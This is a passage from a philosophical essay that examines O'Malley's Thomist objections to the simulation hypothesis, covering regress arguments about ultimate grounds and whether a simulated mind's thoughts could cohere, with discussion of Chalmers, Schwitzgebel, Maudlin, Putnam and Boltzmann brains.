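O'Malley thinks that a person can find out that she is not being deceived. O'Malley distinguishes a direct concept, by which someone knows a cup, from a reflexive concept, by which she knows her own knowing. The person first turns her attention from the cup to her awareness of it. She notices that the cup is more than her experience of it, which O'Malley regards as the first thing any human mind grasps. Then she traces her idea of the cup back through memory and imagination to what her senses received. Since the external senses reach things themselves without forming an image, she can conclude that her experience is in contact with a physical reality at the base level.

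Suppose a computer accurately simulates O'Malley at his desk while he does this. The simulated O'Malley attends to his experience, or at least goes through the corresponding states, and then types that he has verified his contact with base-level reality. He writes the same paper, word for word, whether or not he has any experience and whether or not there are levels beneath his world.

We could never tell from the two reports which of the thinkers was simulated. If the simulated one can reason, he has followed the same steps, found them just as convincing, and reached a conclusion that is false in his case. This shows that the steps, described in a way that fits both thinkers, don't distinguish a simulation from a base level. It doesn't prove that the real O'Malley is wrong, or even that he doesn't know he is right. A dreamer may decide that he is awake, but it doesn't follow that people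 who are awake can't tell. If the real O'Malley knows something that his double doesn't, it must be because his senses actually reach the world.

A Thomist can reply that O'Malley's simulated double hasn't carried out the check. Reflecting on one's own knowledge takes an intellect, and if a computer can't have one, the double only produces sentences that look like the results of reflection. This reply is consistent, but it makes the check unnecessary. If someone knows that computers can't understand anything and that she does, she already knows she isn't a simulated person and doesn't need to trace her idea of a cup back to her senses.

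The reply also fails to cover the brain in a vat, which belongs to a human being who has whatever intellect humans have and can reflect as well as O'Malley can. Poinsot would say of her, as he does of people deceived by their imagination, that she only imagines she senses the cup. This may be true, but she would also imagine that she had traced her experience to its source, so she would not discover her mistake by checking.

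Disjunctivists can answer, without appealing to the intellect, that O'Malley sees a cup and his double only seems to see one. Peacocke argues similarly that seeing a cube is itself evidence, which a deceived person lacks. A person who sees a cube can know that it is a cube. Peacocke thinks that person can then work out that she isn't in a simulation, because a simulation would contain no real cubes. On this view, O'Malley has better evidence than his double, although they describe it in the same words.

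Chalmers objects in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that other information can undermine evidence of this kind. Suppose a reliable authority tells us that half of all people, chosen at random, have just unknowingly taken a drug and are now hallucinating normal-looking surroundings. A woman who seems to see a cat should then be only 50 per cent confident that she sees one, even if she is in the undrugged half. If we knew that 90 per cent of people with experiences like ours were simulated, he argues, each of us should be 90 per cent confident of being simulated, whatever we were actually seeing. He mentions that Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's position suggests the undrugged people might still know what they see, but even she would call it unreasonable of them to believe it.

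The disjunctivist's answer, like Trabbic's reply to the brain in a vat, is therefore weaker against Bostrom's calculation than against the mere claim that we might be deceived, unless the disjunctivist also rejects substrate independence.

If Chalmers is right about virtual objects, the simulated O'Malley is mostly not deceived, although all of these replies assume that he is. He traces his idea of a cup to a cup that exists outside his mind and affects his senses, and there is such a cup, made of bits. He is also right that the cup is more than his experience of it. His only mistake is to add that the cup is not simulated. The original O'Malley takes the check to establish both that his experience puts him in touch with something real and that this reality is not simulated. The first could also be true of his simulated double, and neither of them could establish the second by looking harder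 at the cup.

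## Whether the objects of a simulated mind need an ultimate ground

If the simulated woman's cup consists of bits, it depends on a computer, and we can then ask what the computer depends on. O'Malley objects that without a base level this leads to an infinite regress, and nothing ultimately grounds the cup. He gives the objection only a few lines, but he also relies on the general principle that we can explain a thing only by tracing it back to something final. Kemple's Lyceum Institute essay supplies another part of the argument, the claim that a simulation is always a likeness of something else.

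### The argument and its fourth premise

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A simulated object is a likeness, and a likeness depends on something other than itself.
2. If that other thing is simulated too, it depends on something further.
3. A chain of dependence with no first member explains nothing.
4. A purely simulated mind has no unsimulated member in its chain.
5. So the objects of its experience have no ground.

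This regress is about what an object depends on, whereas O'Malley's is about how we could check images against things.

The fourth premise is true by definition in O'Malley's sense of "purely simulated", which excludes a base level. It is false of the woman in the simulated kitchen, whose chain ends with a computer in an unsimulated room. Her case is also the usual version of the simulation hypothesis. Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, points out that the hypothesis by its nature places a base computer in a natural world. Kemple seems to see this too, since he says an endless chain of simulations would be irrational and then supposes an unsimulated reality so that he has a coherent case to discuss.

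The argument therefore doesn't apply to the case Bostrom and Chalmers care about most. To show that the woman in the kitchen is impossible, O'Malley has to go back to his claims about the senses and the intellect.

The first premise also conflates what a simulation resembles with what it runs on. A flight simulator resembles an aeroplane but runs on a computer, so it would still work if every aeroplane were scrapped, but not if the computer lost power. Kemple allows that a simulated world might resemble only its designer's ideas. He then asks where the designer got those ideas and whether that source might also be in a simulation, and objects that we would never reach a "first" that sets the chain in motion. He has moved from asking where ideas come from to asking what makes something run.

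An object can depend on a computer without having been designed or copied from anything. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, imagines a base level containing infinitely many randomly assembled computers that run every possible program. Some would happen to run a kitchen with a woman in it. Her cup would depend on a computer, although nobody had designed it and it copied nothing. Kemple could refuse to call this a simulation, and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, says something similar about a world that a mindless swamp plant produced by accident. But the woman would be in the same position whether or not we called her world a simulation.

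### What the five cases supply

A ground can be a causal origin, the material or process that makes up a thing, or whatever fixes the meaning of a word or thought. If we assume that virtual cups are real and that meaning depends on a person's history, the five cases supply these grounds as follows.

| Case | What causes the experience | What the cup consists in | What fixes the meaning of "cup" |
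|---|---|---|---|
| Implant wearer | A physical cup, through a camera and electrodes | Clay | Past dealings with physical cups |
| Envatted brain | A physical computer | States of that computer | Physical cups if it entered the vat recently, virtual cups if it has always been there |
| Emulated brain with a camera | A physical cup, through a camera and a computer | Clay | Dealings with cups through the camera, or the history of the brain it copies |
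| Simulated person | Part of a program on a physical computer | States of that computer | Dealings with virtual cups |
| Same person without a base level | Part of a program on a simulated computer, and so on without end | States of that computer, which consist in states of another, and so on without end | Dealings with virtual cups |

Removing the base level changes the causes and what the cup consists in, but not the meaning, which for Putnam and Chalmers comes from the cups she has drunk from. Kemple would disagree, because he thinks the meaning we find in a simulated world must come from some mind outside it. In a note he adds that an artificial intelligence that produced the simulation must have received its directives from elsewhere. That may be true of the program's instructions, but a child can learn the word "cup" from cups and from other people without knowing who made them.

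Schwitzgebel describes a one-way dependence between the levels. Destroying the computer destroys the kitchen, but normally nothing the woman does in her kitchen can destroy the computer. He thinks it is reasonable to call the computer more fundamental, whether we say it grounds the events in the kitchen or that those events consist in what it does. Chalmers could agree, since a clay cup depends on its particles in much the same one-sided way.

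### Whether a ground must resemble what it grounds

O'Malley thinks he can trace his experience back to a physical base level. Schwitzgebel's paper contains a case in which the base level isn't physical or even in space. The case relies on Alan Turing's result that a very simple machine can in principle carry out any computation a supercomputer can. The machine has a limited number of internal states. Following fixed rules, it reads a symbol on a tape, replaces it with another, changes its state, and moves one step left or right.

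Schwitzgebel imagines an immaterial soul, Angel, doing the same work. Angel has a perfect memory but no size or position. His moods, which range from extreme sadness to extreme happiness, serve as the machine's states, and musical notes he imagines serve as its symbols. He keeps a running total instead of moving along a tape, and he remembers one note for each whole number. If he is 23 per cent happy and the note for his current total is a certain E, a rule might require him to replace that E with a G in his memory, become 52 per cent happy, and add one to his total.

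If it makes no difference what a computer is made of, Angel could run the simulated kitchen. The woman would see a red cup on a table, but beneath it there would be only a mind changing its mood and recalling notes. Schwitzgebel doesn't think this is likely. He uses it to show how space might belong to the way things appear to us and not to things as they are in themselves, a view like Immanuel Kant's. Searle and Beisbart would not be persuaded, because they deny that running the right program on just any equipment would produce experience.

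One objection is that Angel must keep track of which things are near each other in the kitchen, so perhaps he contains space after all. Chalmers might well agree, since he holds that space is whatever plays the role of space. Schwitzgebel answers that if this role includes causing spatial experiences, then things are spatial only in relation to minds like ours, which is close to what Kant thought. Either way, something about Angel has to change when the cup moves to the left. The ground of the kitchen must therefore have a structure that corresponds to the kitchen's, but it doesn't have to be red, round, or located in space.

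A Thomist can't easily demand a closer resemblance. Aquinas did hold that effects resemble their causes, but he allowed the resemblance to be remote. He thought that the sun helped to generate living things, which are not much like the sun, and that creatures resemble God only by analogy. (His own angels couldn't do Angel's job, because he thought that imagination needs a bodily organ and that angels have no bodies.)

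Kemple also objects that we could say nothing about a reality entirely unlike the one we know, and that believing in an unknowable cause of our experience breaks the rule against assuming more causes than we need. This is a good reason not to believe in Angel, but it doesn't show that Angel couldn't ground a kitchen. Cups consisted of molecules before anyone had heard of molecules. Aquinas himself taught that in this life we can know that God exists but not what God is, so he can't have thought that an ultimate ground must be something we can understand.

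### Chains that never end

The remaining case is the one without a base level. Aquinas distinguished two kinds of causal series, only one of which needs a first member. In the other kind, an earlier cause can be gone before a later one acts, as when a man has a son after his own father has died. Aquinas believed on faith that the world had a beginning, but he thought that reason alone couldn't rule out a series of fathers and sons running back forever. By contrast, when a hand moves a stone with a stick, the stick can move the stone only while the hand is moving the stick. Aquinas held that a series like this needs a first mover, because every other member only passes on what it receives.

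O'Malley accepts something like an endless series of the first kind. In his conclusion he grants that nobody can trace the action of signs back to a first point in time, since there was always earlier activity of this kind, even before the person existed. So his objection must be that things cannot depend on one another without end at a single moment, not that a history cannot be long or endless.

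A stack of simulations does involve dependence of this kind. If someone unplugs the computer that runs the woman's kitchen, the kitchen stops. If that computer is simulated too, unplugging the computer that runs it stops both. A stack with no top would be like an endless chain of extension leads, each plugged into the next, with no wall socket. Most of us would expect a lamp plugged into the near end to stay dark.

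That makes the Thomist position attractive, but the argument for it has a gap. The stick stops if we take away the hand, which shows that a series with a first member depends on that member, but not that every series must have one. We are confident that the leads need a source of power because we already know that electricity comes from generators, but we have no such knowledge about what ultimately keeps a world going.

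In his 2003 paper *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, Jonathan Schaffer asks whether we have any evidence that matter has a lowest level. Physicists once took atoms to be indivisible, then found electrons, protons and neutrons, and later found that protons and neutrons contain quarks. Schaffer argues that this history gives us no more reason to expect an end than to expect further levels. If the levels never end, he suggests, we should stop thinking of particles as more real than cups. His emphasis changed in a 2010 paper defending monism, the view that the whole cosmos is the basic thing. There he holds that something must be basic because otherwise nothing would ever come to have being.

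His earlier paper raises a problem for O'Malley because the possibility it describes applies to ordinary objects too. If every particle consists of smaller ones, a clay cup has no lowest layer either. It would be strange to tell a woman looking at the cup that she can't see it, or that her experience makes no sense, until physicists find the smallest particle. A Thomist can reply that a natural substance is more basic than its parts, so the chain ends with the clay rather than the particles. But this argument relies on a theory of substance as well as the general principle that chains must end.

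Ross Cameron, in *Turtles All the Way Down* (2008), shares the intuition that dependence must end somewhere, but finds it hard to justify. The best support he can find is that a theory is more unified if it explains all dependent things by the same basic things. He accepts that this is a reason to believe that the actual world has a basic level, but not that every possible world has one. O'Malley needs every possible world to have one, because he claims that the simulation hypothesis is metaphysically impossible.

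Ricki Bliss argues in *Viciousness and the Structure of Reality* (2013) that a regress is vicious only if it fails to explain what we wanted it to explain. Leibniz gives an example. Suppose a geometry book has always existed, and people made each copy from an earlier one. We can explain the contents of any copy by pointing to the copy before it, but this doesn't explain why there are any such books, or why they are about geometry rather than cookery.

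The endless stack is similar. The cup looks red because of what a program stores, the program runs because a computer runs it, and that computer runs because of the one above. Each of these questions has an answer, so the third premise is false if it means that such a chain explains nothing at all. The chain doesn't explain why there are any running computers at all, but we can also ask why a base level exists. Someone who thinks that the unsimulated universe just exists, for no further reason, needs to say why an endless stack couldn't just exist too. O'Malley doesn't think that the universe just exists, so unsimulated matter isn't an ultimate ground on his view either.

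If Aquinas was right and there can be no endless stack, a simulated stone would be just as impossible in such a stack as a simulated woman, so the point isn't specific to minds. It would follow that if we are simulated, there is a base level somewhere above us, but we couldn't conclude that we live on the base level ourselves.

If such a stack were possible, the verdicts of functionalists, Grice and Lewis on the woman in it would still depend on whether her world contained causes. Each computer would act only because of what happened in the next one up. If second-hand causal power must ultimately come from something that has causal power of its own, nothing in her world would cause anything. But if it can exist without such a source, the missing base level would change none of these verdicts.

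### Worlds below and worlds above

People in a simulation might build simulations of their own, so a world could have others beneath it as well as above it. Computing power limits how far down this can go. Take an invented example in which the base computer performs 10^40 operations a second. The people in each world can spare a thousandth of the power that runs their world, and a world needs at least 10^16 operations a second. The nth world below the base then gets

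10^40 / 1,000^n = 10^(40 − 3n) operations a second.

The first nested world gets 10^37 and the second gets 10^34. The eighth gets 10^16, which is exactly enough. A ninth would get only 10^13, so there can be no more than eight nested levels.

A more powerful base computer adds few levels of simulation. *Simulation Inferences* discusses the physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that works at the limits set by physics. Lloyd calculated that it could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. That is 50 billion times as many as in the example, but it would allow only three more levels, because each new level needs a thousand times more computing power at the base.

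The limit also depends on how fast the nested worlds have to run. *Simulation Inferences* cites Bostrom's rough estimate that simulating a world would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. At 10^16 operations a second, even the lower figure would take 10^17 seconds, or about three billion years by the base-level clock. The people inside wouldn't notice, because their clocks and their thoughts would slow down together. If speed doesn't matter, the number of levels depends on how much memory the base computer has and how long it lasts.

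The same calculation sets no limit on how many worlds could lie above the woman's. If each world passes on only a thousandth of its computing power, and hers gets 10^16 operations a second, then the world above has 10^19, the one above that has 10^22, and so on. Each number is finite, and there is no contradiction in there being no largest one. But on that assumption, a stack without a base level would have to contain ever more powerful computers, without end.

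The woman also can't use her own physics to work out what the higher levels are like. Drob notes that if simulators programmed the laws of nature we observe, using those laws to reason about the simulators is very speculative. This matters for an argument by the astrophysicist Franco Vazza. According to Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, Vazza's 2025 paper shows that a universe like ours could not simulate a similar universe. Simulism replies that this doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. If Vazza's result is correct, it limits what we could build and means that simulators in a universe like ours could not run a complete copy of it. It doesn't exclude simulators with different physics, or a simulation that leaves out most of the universe.

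### A universe that simulates itself

It may seem impossible for a universe to contain a complete simulation of itself, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, and that simulated computer would have to run a simulation too. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses a recursion problem of this sort to conclude that no computer, however powerful, could simulate a universe from within. It finds nothing to prevent someone from simulating one from outside.

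Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe of a certain kind could simulate itself. He divides a universe into a computer and everything else. If w is the state of everything else and n is the state of the computer, a function g gives the state of the whole at any later time t:

g(t, w₀, n₀) = (w_t, n_t)

One universe simulates another if, for any starting state of the second and any later time, we can set up the first so that its computer eventually stops with its memory containing a full description of the second universe at that time.

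Wolpert then shows that a universe can simulate itself if a computer could calculate how the universe develops and the universe can contain a computer able to run any program. The proof uses a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can be written to obtain its own complete description and calculate with it. Programmers use the same method to write programs that print their own code. A finite description is enough for the computer to work out what it will do, so it doesn't need to start with an endless series of copies inside copies.

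Wolpert's result assumes that time passes in separate steps, that each state of the universe determines the next, and that the computer's memory can grow without limit while its surroundings have finitely many states. He doesn't claim that our universe is like this or that anyone could build such a computer here, and by "universe" he may mean only a simplified description of part of one. His result is compatible with the example in which nesting stops at eight levels, because each computer in that example had a fixed budget.

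Wolpert says that if we ran such a simulation, there would be two identical, equally real instances of us. The simulated instance would be slower than the world of the people running it, and they would eventually notice the lag. He thinks it would make no sense to ask which instance was really us.

If a universe simulated itself, the simulated instance would depend on the outer one but not the other way round, because the outer instance would contain the computer running the simulation. If that computer broke down, only the simulated instance would stop. The outer instance might also depend on a computer outside it, and its inhabitants would have no way to tell. Wolpert's theorem leaves open whether that series has a first member, so it doesn't give O'Malley's opponents an example of a world without a ground.

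His assumption that a computer could calculate how the universe develops is also disputed. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of physics would have to include truths that no algorithm can reach, and that our universe is therefore "definitely not a simulation". *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidability limits what we can know, not what the universe can do. For example, no general method can tell us whether any given program will ever stop, but an ordinary computer can still run the program one step at a time. To show that a computer couldn't simulate our universe, we would need to find a physical process that does something no Turing machine can do, and nobody has found one. Even that discovery would count only against a perfect simulation of all of physics, which simulating the woman's kitchen might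 not require.

### God as the last ground

O'Malley writes as a Christian who believes that God created the world. If he is right, there is an ultimate ground whether or not anybody is simulated. God would sustain both the clay of an ordinary cup and the hardware that a virtual cup depends on. This might hold even without a base level. Aquinas thought that a world with no beginning would depend on God just as much as a world that began, and that God sustains each thing directly, not only through other things. So God could ground every level in an endless stack of simulations, and it wouldn't follow that the objects in it have no ground. O'Malley would need to argue instead that God could not or would not create such a stack.

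George Berkeley went further and denied that matter exists. In his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he argued that a cup is a collection of ideas, such as red, round and hard, which God produces in us according to regular rules. On his view, there is no material cup that these ideas resemble. O'Malley would reject this, but it gives the cup an ultimate ground without a physical base level, so showing that we need an ultimate ground isn't enough to show that we need a physical base level.

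The people who run a simulation are poor candidates for an ultimate ground. Drob quotes Chalmers's joke that our creator may be "just some teenage hacker in the next universe up". Such a person could work miracles in the woman's kitchen and even give her a life after death, but would still be finite and dependent on something else. Drob therefore proposes that anything we call ultimate must hold in every world, simulated or not. A god who is only the maker of our world might fail this test.

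Drob also discusses Eric Steinhart, who ends the regress with an infinite computer that programs itself and lies beyond all the simulations. Steinhart identifies this computer with God. Drob finds the idea ad hoc, and adds that infinite power wouldn't prevent the computer from being cruel. He would rather identify God with mind and with values such as truth and compassion. He argues that we can imagine a simulated world in which light travels at a different speed, but not one in which it is right to torture children.

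Even if Drob is right that values hold in every world, they don't support a cup the way a computer does. The fact that cruelty is wrong everywhere doesn't explain why there is a cup on the woman's table. Drob mentions one view that would connect values to what exists, the philosopher John Leslie's suggestion that the world exists because it ought to. Without such a connection, values can't be the first member of O'Malley's chain.

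A ground can also end a chain without being something anyone would want to rely on. In his 2024 paper, Schwitzgebel treats "god" as a relational word, like "parent". A simulator may be a god in relation to our world, able to pause, alter or delete it on a whim, and an unimpressive adolescent in his own. Schwitzgebel would rather depend on "a large, stable rock", which has no intentions toward us. The woman whose world runs on a teenager's computer has a ground for the cup in front of her, but little reason to expect the cup to be there tomorrow.

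## Why one thought would follow another in a simulated mind

While the program runs, the thoughts of the woman in the simulated kitchen seem connected. She sees her cup, remembers that it is full, and reaches for it carefully. O'Malley denies that a purely simulated mind could have this order. He says there would be no reason for any of its cognitive acts to follow another "in a coherent, continuous manner", although ours undeniably do.

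He asserts this in one sentence without argument, but other remarks in his paper suggest what he has in mind. He says that human experience has an underlying continuity in the way we meet the world through sensation, and that the simulation hypothesis posits a radical break in that continuity. He traces the coherence of experience to the intellect's first recognition that something exists beyond its own experience. So the senses and the intellect keep human thought in order, and a simulated mind would have neither.

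To turn this into an argument, O'Malley would have to show that nothing else could put thoughts in the same order. A pianist and a player piano, for example, play the notes of a waltz in the same order for different reasons. He would also have to show that a mind without the right connections would seem disordered to itself. Otherwise, the fact that our thoughts seem to cohere wouldn't be evidence that we aren't purely simulated.

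### A cup, a head and an expectation

The direct reply is that a program contains a rule that fixes the next state of the woman and her kitchen from the present one. Suppose her table has numbered places along it, and a red cup is sliding past them towards a bread bin that will stop it at place 5. The program stores three numbers: c is the cup's place, h is the place her head is facing, and m is how far she expects the cup to move in the next step. At each step the program calculates new values, c′, h′ and m′:

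- c′ = c + 1, unless the cup is already at 5, in which case it stays there.
- h′ = c + m. She turns her head to where she expects the cup to be.
- m′ = m + (c′ − h′). She corrects her expectation by the distance between the cup and the place she is facing.

At the start, the cup is at place 2, she is facing it, and she expects it to stay put.

| Step | Cup (c) | Head (h) | Expected movement (m) |
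|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

At step 1 the cup has moved and she is still facing its old place, so she starts to expect movement. At steps 2 and 3 she follows it correctly. At step 4 she looks one place too far because the bin has stopped the cup, so she stops expecting it to move. Each row results from the row above. If somebody had removed the bin after step 3, the cup would have reached place 6, and she would have been facing it and kept expecting it to move.

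A program that simulated a brain would store billions of numbers rather than three, but it would work in the same way, so each state of the simulated brain would have a cause in the state before it. The same rule could run without a base level if such a world could contain causes.

A rule doesn't guarantee that the states follow one another sensibly, though. If the program subtracted the correction from her expectation instead of adding it, she would be facing place 1 by step 3, with the cup at place 5. Her states would still follow a rule, but she would look further and further from the cup she was trying to watch. A faithful simulation avoids this because it copies how a working brain gets from one state to the next. If the brain's thoughts are coherent, and the simulated woman has thoughts, hers should be coherent too.

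### Causes and reasons

O'Malley may mean something stricter by "reason". Suppose the woman sees her cup sliding towards the edge of the table and thinks that it will fall. Seeing it slide gives her a reason to think so. If a blow to the head had made her think the same thing, her thought would have had a cause but no reason. On this reading, O'Malley is complaining that a program's states never follow one another because of what they are about. The program's rules for the cup would work just as well for a spot of light moving along a wall.

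The writer C. S. Lewis made a similar argument in *Miracles* (1947), claiming that we can't trust a thought if irrational causes fully explain it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied the following year that we can ask whether someone's reasoning is good without asking what produced it. Fully explaining how a mathematician's nerves and muscles produced each line of a proof wouldn't make the proof invalid.

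Anscombe's reply doesn't explain why the causes and the reasons should agree. In a calculator they agree because engineers designed the circuits to make the changes that arithmetic justifies. Evolution and learning presumably did something similar in the brain, and a faithful simulation would preserve that agreement. Neurons also fire because of voltages and chemicals, whatever their firing is about. If having physical causes rules out thinking for a reason, it rules it out in living brains too.

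O'Malley would probably accept this about brains, since he thinks understanding belongs to an immaterial intellect. But then his claim about continuity depends on his claim about the intellect and, like his method of checking from the inside, adds nothing to it.

### Recordings, pauses and dust

The reply from rules works only if each state produces the next. Suppose an engineer saves the five states in the table and later plays them back, copying each row into the computer's memory in turn. The memory holds the same numbers in the same order, but step 4 no longer results from step 3. If she changed the cup's place at step 3 of the playback, step 4 would be the same as before. O'Malley's complaint is fair here, since one state follows another only because the engineer saved them in that order. Chalmers (1996) argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a videotape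 of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he did but would not be a cognitive system, because cognition requires at least the possibility of a different sequence.

Pauses are much less disruptive. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, imagines a machine that takes one step every thousand years and is taken apart between steps, with its parts widely scattered. If running the right program is enough to produce a toothache, this machine could have one that lasted billions of years. Maudlin finds this very odd but can't see how to turn it into an objection. In the kitchen, the numbers stored before a pause would still determine what came after it, and the woman wouldn't notice a gap. People under general anaesthetic also have gaps in their experience, but they wake up knowing who they are because their brains have kept a record.

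In a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, which Maudlin discusses, scientists cut the connections between a brain's neurons and give each neuron a device that makes it fire at the right moment. They then scatter the neurons across the universe. The pattern of firing stays the same, but each neuron is now playing back its own recording, so if one failed to fire, the others would still fire as before. Maudlin says that the scattered brain therefore no longer runs the same program, so a computational theory can deny that it has any experience.

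The novelist Greg Egan took the idea further in *Permutation City* (1994). His character Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself out of order, so that the computer produces a later mental state first and then works backwards through the earlier ones. The copy notices nothing strange. In *The Dust Theory*, Egan admits that this would almost certainly be impossible, because nobody could calculate the later state without first calculating thousands of states in between. He suggests that a computer could calculate the states in some obscure code and then produce the readable versions in any order.

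Durham concludes that neither the order of a mind's states nor the computer matters. If the states occurred as patterns in dust scattered through space and time, they would still form a life, even though none of them affected the others. Egan answers the natural objection that conscious states have to cause one another by saying that, according to the theory, causation is nothing more than correlations between states.

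That is a very weak idea of causation. In the table, the number 5 for the cup at step 3 explains why the cup is still there at step 4, and changing it would have changed what followed. Two specks of dust a million years apart that happen to fit the same two rows have no such connection. Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, though he has yet to hear a convincing, purely logical refutation of it. His evidence against it is that our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a world with uniform laws by billions to one.

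### Whether a rock could run the program

In 1988 Putnam argued that finding the right series of states is far too easy. He claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, meaning any machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Light and gravity from outside keep changing an object such as a rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. In his example, we can therefore name its states in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 s1 to s7. An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, could go through the sequence ABABABA. If we let A stand for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the same sequence.

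In the same way, we could match five minutes of a rock's existence to the five rows of the table. With enough minutes, we could match a rock to a simulated brain. If going through the right states were enough for experience, rocks would have experiences like ours. Putnam took this to show that computation can't be the basis of the mind.

Chalmers answers that Putnam has matched the rock to only one run of the automaton. That isn't enough for Chalmers, who requires the rules to hold even for states that never occur and in slightly different surroundings. We can label the rock's fourth minute "cup at 5, head at 5, expected movement 1", but nothing about the rock determines what it would have done if the bread bin hadn't been there.

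Chalmers finds that Putnam can repair the argument for very simple automata. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a different series, and we can match the extra series to the automaton's states that didn't come up in the first. Such an object implements every automaton that takes no inputs and whose states have no parts. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind.

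A brain state has many parts that can vary separately. An object could match such a system by relabelling only if each part of the object kept a record of all the parts at every earlier step. An object matching a three-part system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps, so no rock could do this. Chalmers admits that his definition would still count such an object as an implementation if one could exist. He thinks it shouldn't, and leaves others to find the missing condition.

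Bishop argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited period, any open physical system goes through the same series of states as a given program running on a given input. If an experience depends only on what happens while it lasts, it is hard to see why it should matter what the system would have done on another occasion.

### Machinery that never moves

Maudlin had already built a whole argument on this difficulty. It concerns three claims:

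1. There is a program such that any machine that runs it on the right data has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
2. Nothing has that experience unless it is performing a computation that isn't trivial.
3. The experience a system has during a period depends only on the physical activity in the system during that period.

Someone who thinks that computation produces experience has to accept the first two claims, and the third seems hard to deny. Maudlin argues that the three can't all be true.

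He starts with a machine called Klara that runs the toothache program. It stores its data in a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. For any given run, we can work out in advance which troughs Klara will visit, in what order, and what it will do to each. So we can arrange the troughs in that order and replace Klara with an arm that travels along the row, filling some troughs and emptying others. Because the arm would do the same thing whatever was in the troughs, it is a playback, and by the second claim it has no toothache.

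Maudlin then puts a float in each trough and connects each float to its own spare copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy at the corresponding stage of the program. If a trough contained the wrong data, its float would move and pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over from the arm. He calls the apparatus Olympia. Because Olympia would respond correctly to any data, it is running the program, so by the first claim it has a toothache.

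On the run that Maudlin describes, all the data are as expected, so no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still. The physical activity is the same as when the arm worked alone, so by the third claim the experience must be the same too. But the first two claims imply that Olympia has a toothache and the arm does not.

A small change makes the result harder to accept. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare copy, without touching them. If a float pulled out the block, the gears would now jam against the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. Adding the metal would therefore have to stop the toothache, even though the metal touches nothing.

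Chalmers mentions this argument in a note to his 1996 paper but leaves it for a separate treatment. *Conscious Computations* replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the computations a machine actually performs. A functionalist could develop this by saying that Klara and Olympia get the same results by different processes, and that only Klara's process produces experience. That seems right about the machines, but it gives up the claim Maudlin was attacking, that running the program is enough for experience.

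The other option is to reject the third claim and say that experience also depends on what a system would do in other circumstances. Lewis said something similar about seeing when he concluded that an idle censor could stop a person from seeing a cup. Maudlin replies that two periods of activity in the same brain might then match neuron for neuron, yet the person might be conscious only in the first because someone had since cut a connection that neither period used. Few neuroscientists would take that possibility seriously.

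Maudlin thinks that the active causal connections between a system's parts must matter as well as its program, but he doesn't conclude that a machine made of silicon or water pipes couldn't be conscious. An ordinary run of the simulated kitchen has these causal connections, since the stored position of the cup helps to determine where the woman's head turns next. (Beisbart would object that a processor comes between them.) So Maudlin's argument counts against a playback with backup machinery, and against the view that a program alone is enough, but it doesn't show that the woman's thoughts would be unconnected.

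### Boltzmann brains

There is one kind of mind to which O'Malley's description would apply almost word for word. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained why heat spreads out and things become disordered: there are far more disordered arrangements of particles than ordered ones. A system left alone for long enough will still fall into an ordered arrangement now and then by chance. The probability of such a fluctuation is roughly proportional to

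e^(−ΔS),

where ΔS is the drop in entropy, a measure of disorder, in suitable units. Small fluctuations are therefore enormously more common than large ones. A drop of 50 units, for instance, is e^50 times as likely as a drop of 100, or about 5 × 10^21 times.

Some cosmological theories imply that the universe will last long enough for chance fluctuations to assemble vast numbers of brains, called Boltzmann brains, in otherwise empty space. Assembling one brain this way takes a far smaller fluctuation than assembling a planet with people on it. A Boltzmann brain might seem to see a red cup and remember making the coffee in it, although neither ever existed. Its memories would fit together only by accident, and it would usually fall apart a moment later. If it had another thought before then, there would be little reason to expect the thought to make sense.

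The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that nobody could be justified in believing that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. We believe the relevant cosmology because of observations that we remember people making. If I am a Boltzmann brain, chance produced those memories, and they are no evidence about cosmology or anything else. Carroll calls the belief cognitively unstable because accepting it removes the reason for holding it. I could still be a Boltzmann brain, but the argument shows that I can't conclude that I am one and still trust the reasoning that led me there.

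The simulated woman remembers making coffee because an earlier state of the program included her making it, and that state changed her simulated brain. O'Malley could make a similar argument if a simulated mind's thoughts followed one another by accident, but her memory has the same sort of history as ours. The exception is someone created yesterday along with the simulation, whose memories of last year come from whoever supplied them.

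Believing that we live in a simulation can still somewhat weaken the support for that belief, because Bostrom's calculation relies on our own physics, which, as Drob noted, is a speculative guide to the simulators' world. But a simulated person, unlike a Boltzmann brain, could trust her memories of the kitchen and her ability to do arithmetic.

### What joins the thoughts of ordinary minds

Philosophers have found it hard to explain what gives our own thoughts their order, though O'Malley assumes that we know. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume said that one idea tends to bring another to mind if the two resemble each other, or if their objects are close together in space or time or related as cause and effect. The sight of a cup might make a woman think of a similar cup, the table it usually stands on, or the friend who broke its handle. Hume could find no self behind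 these perceptions. He compared the mind to a republic, which stays the same republic while its citizens and laws change, because each generation gives rise to the next.

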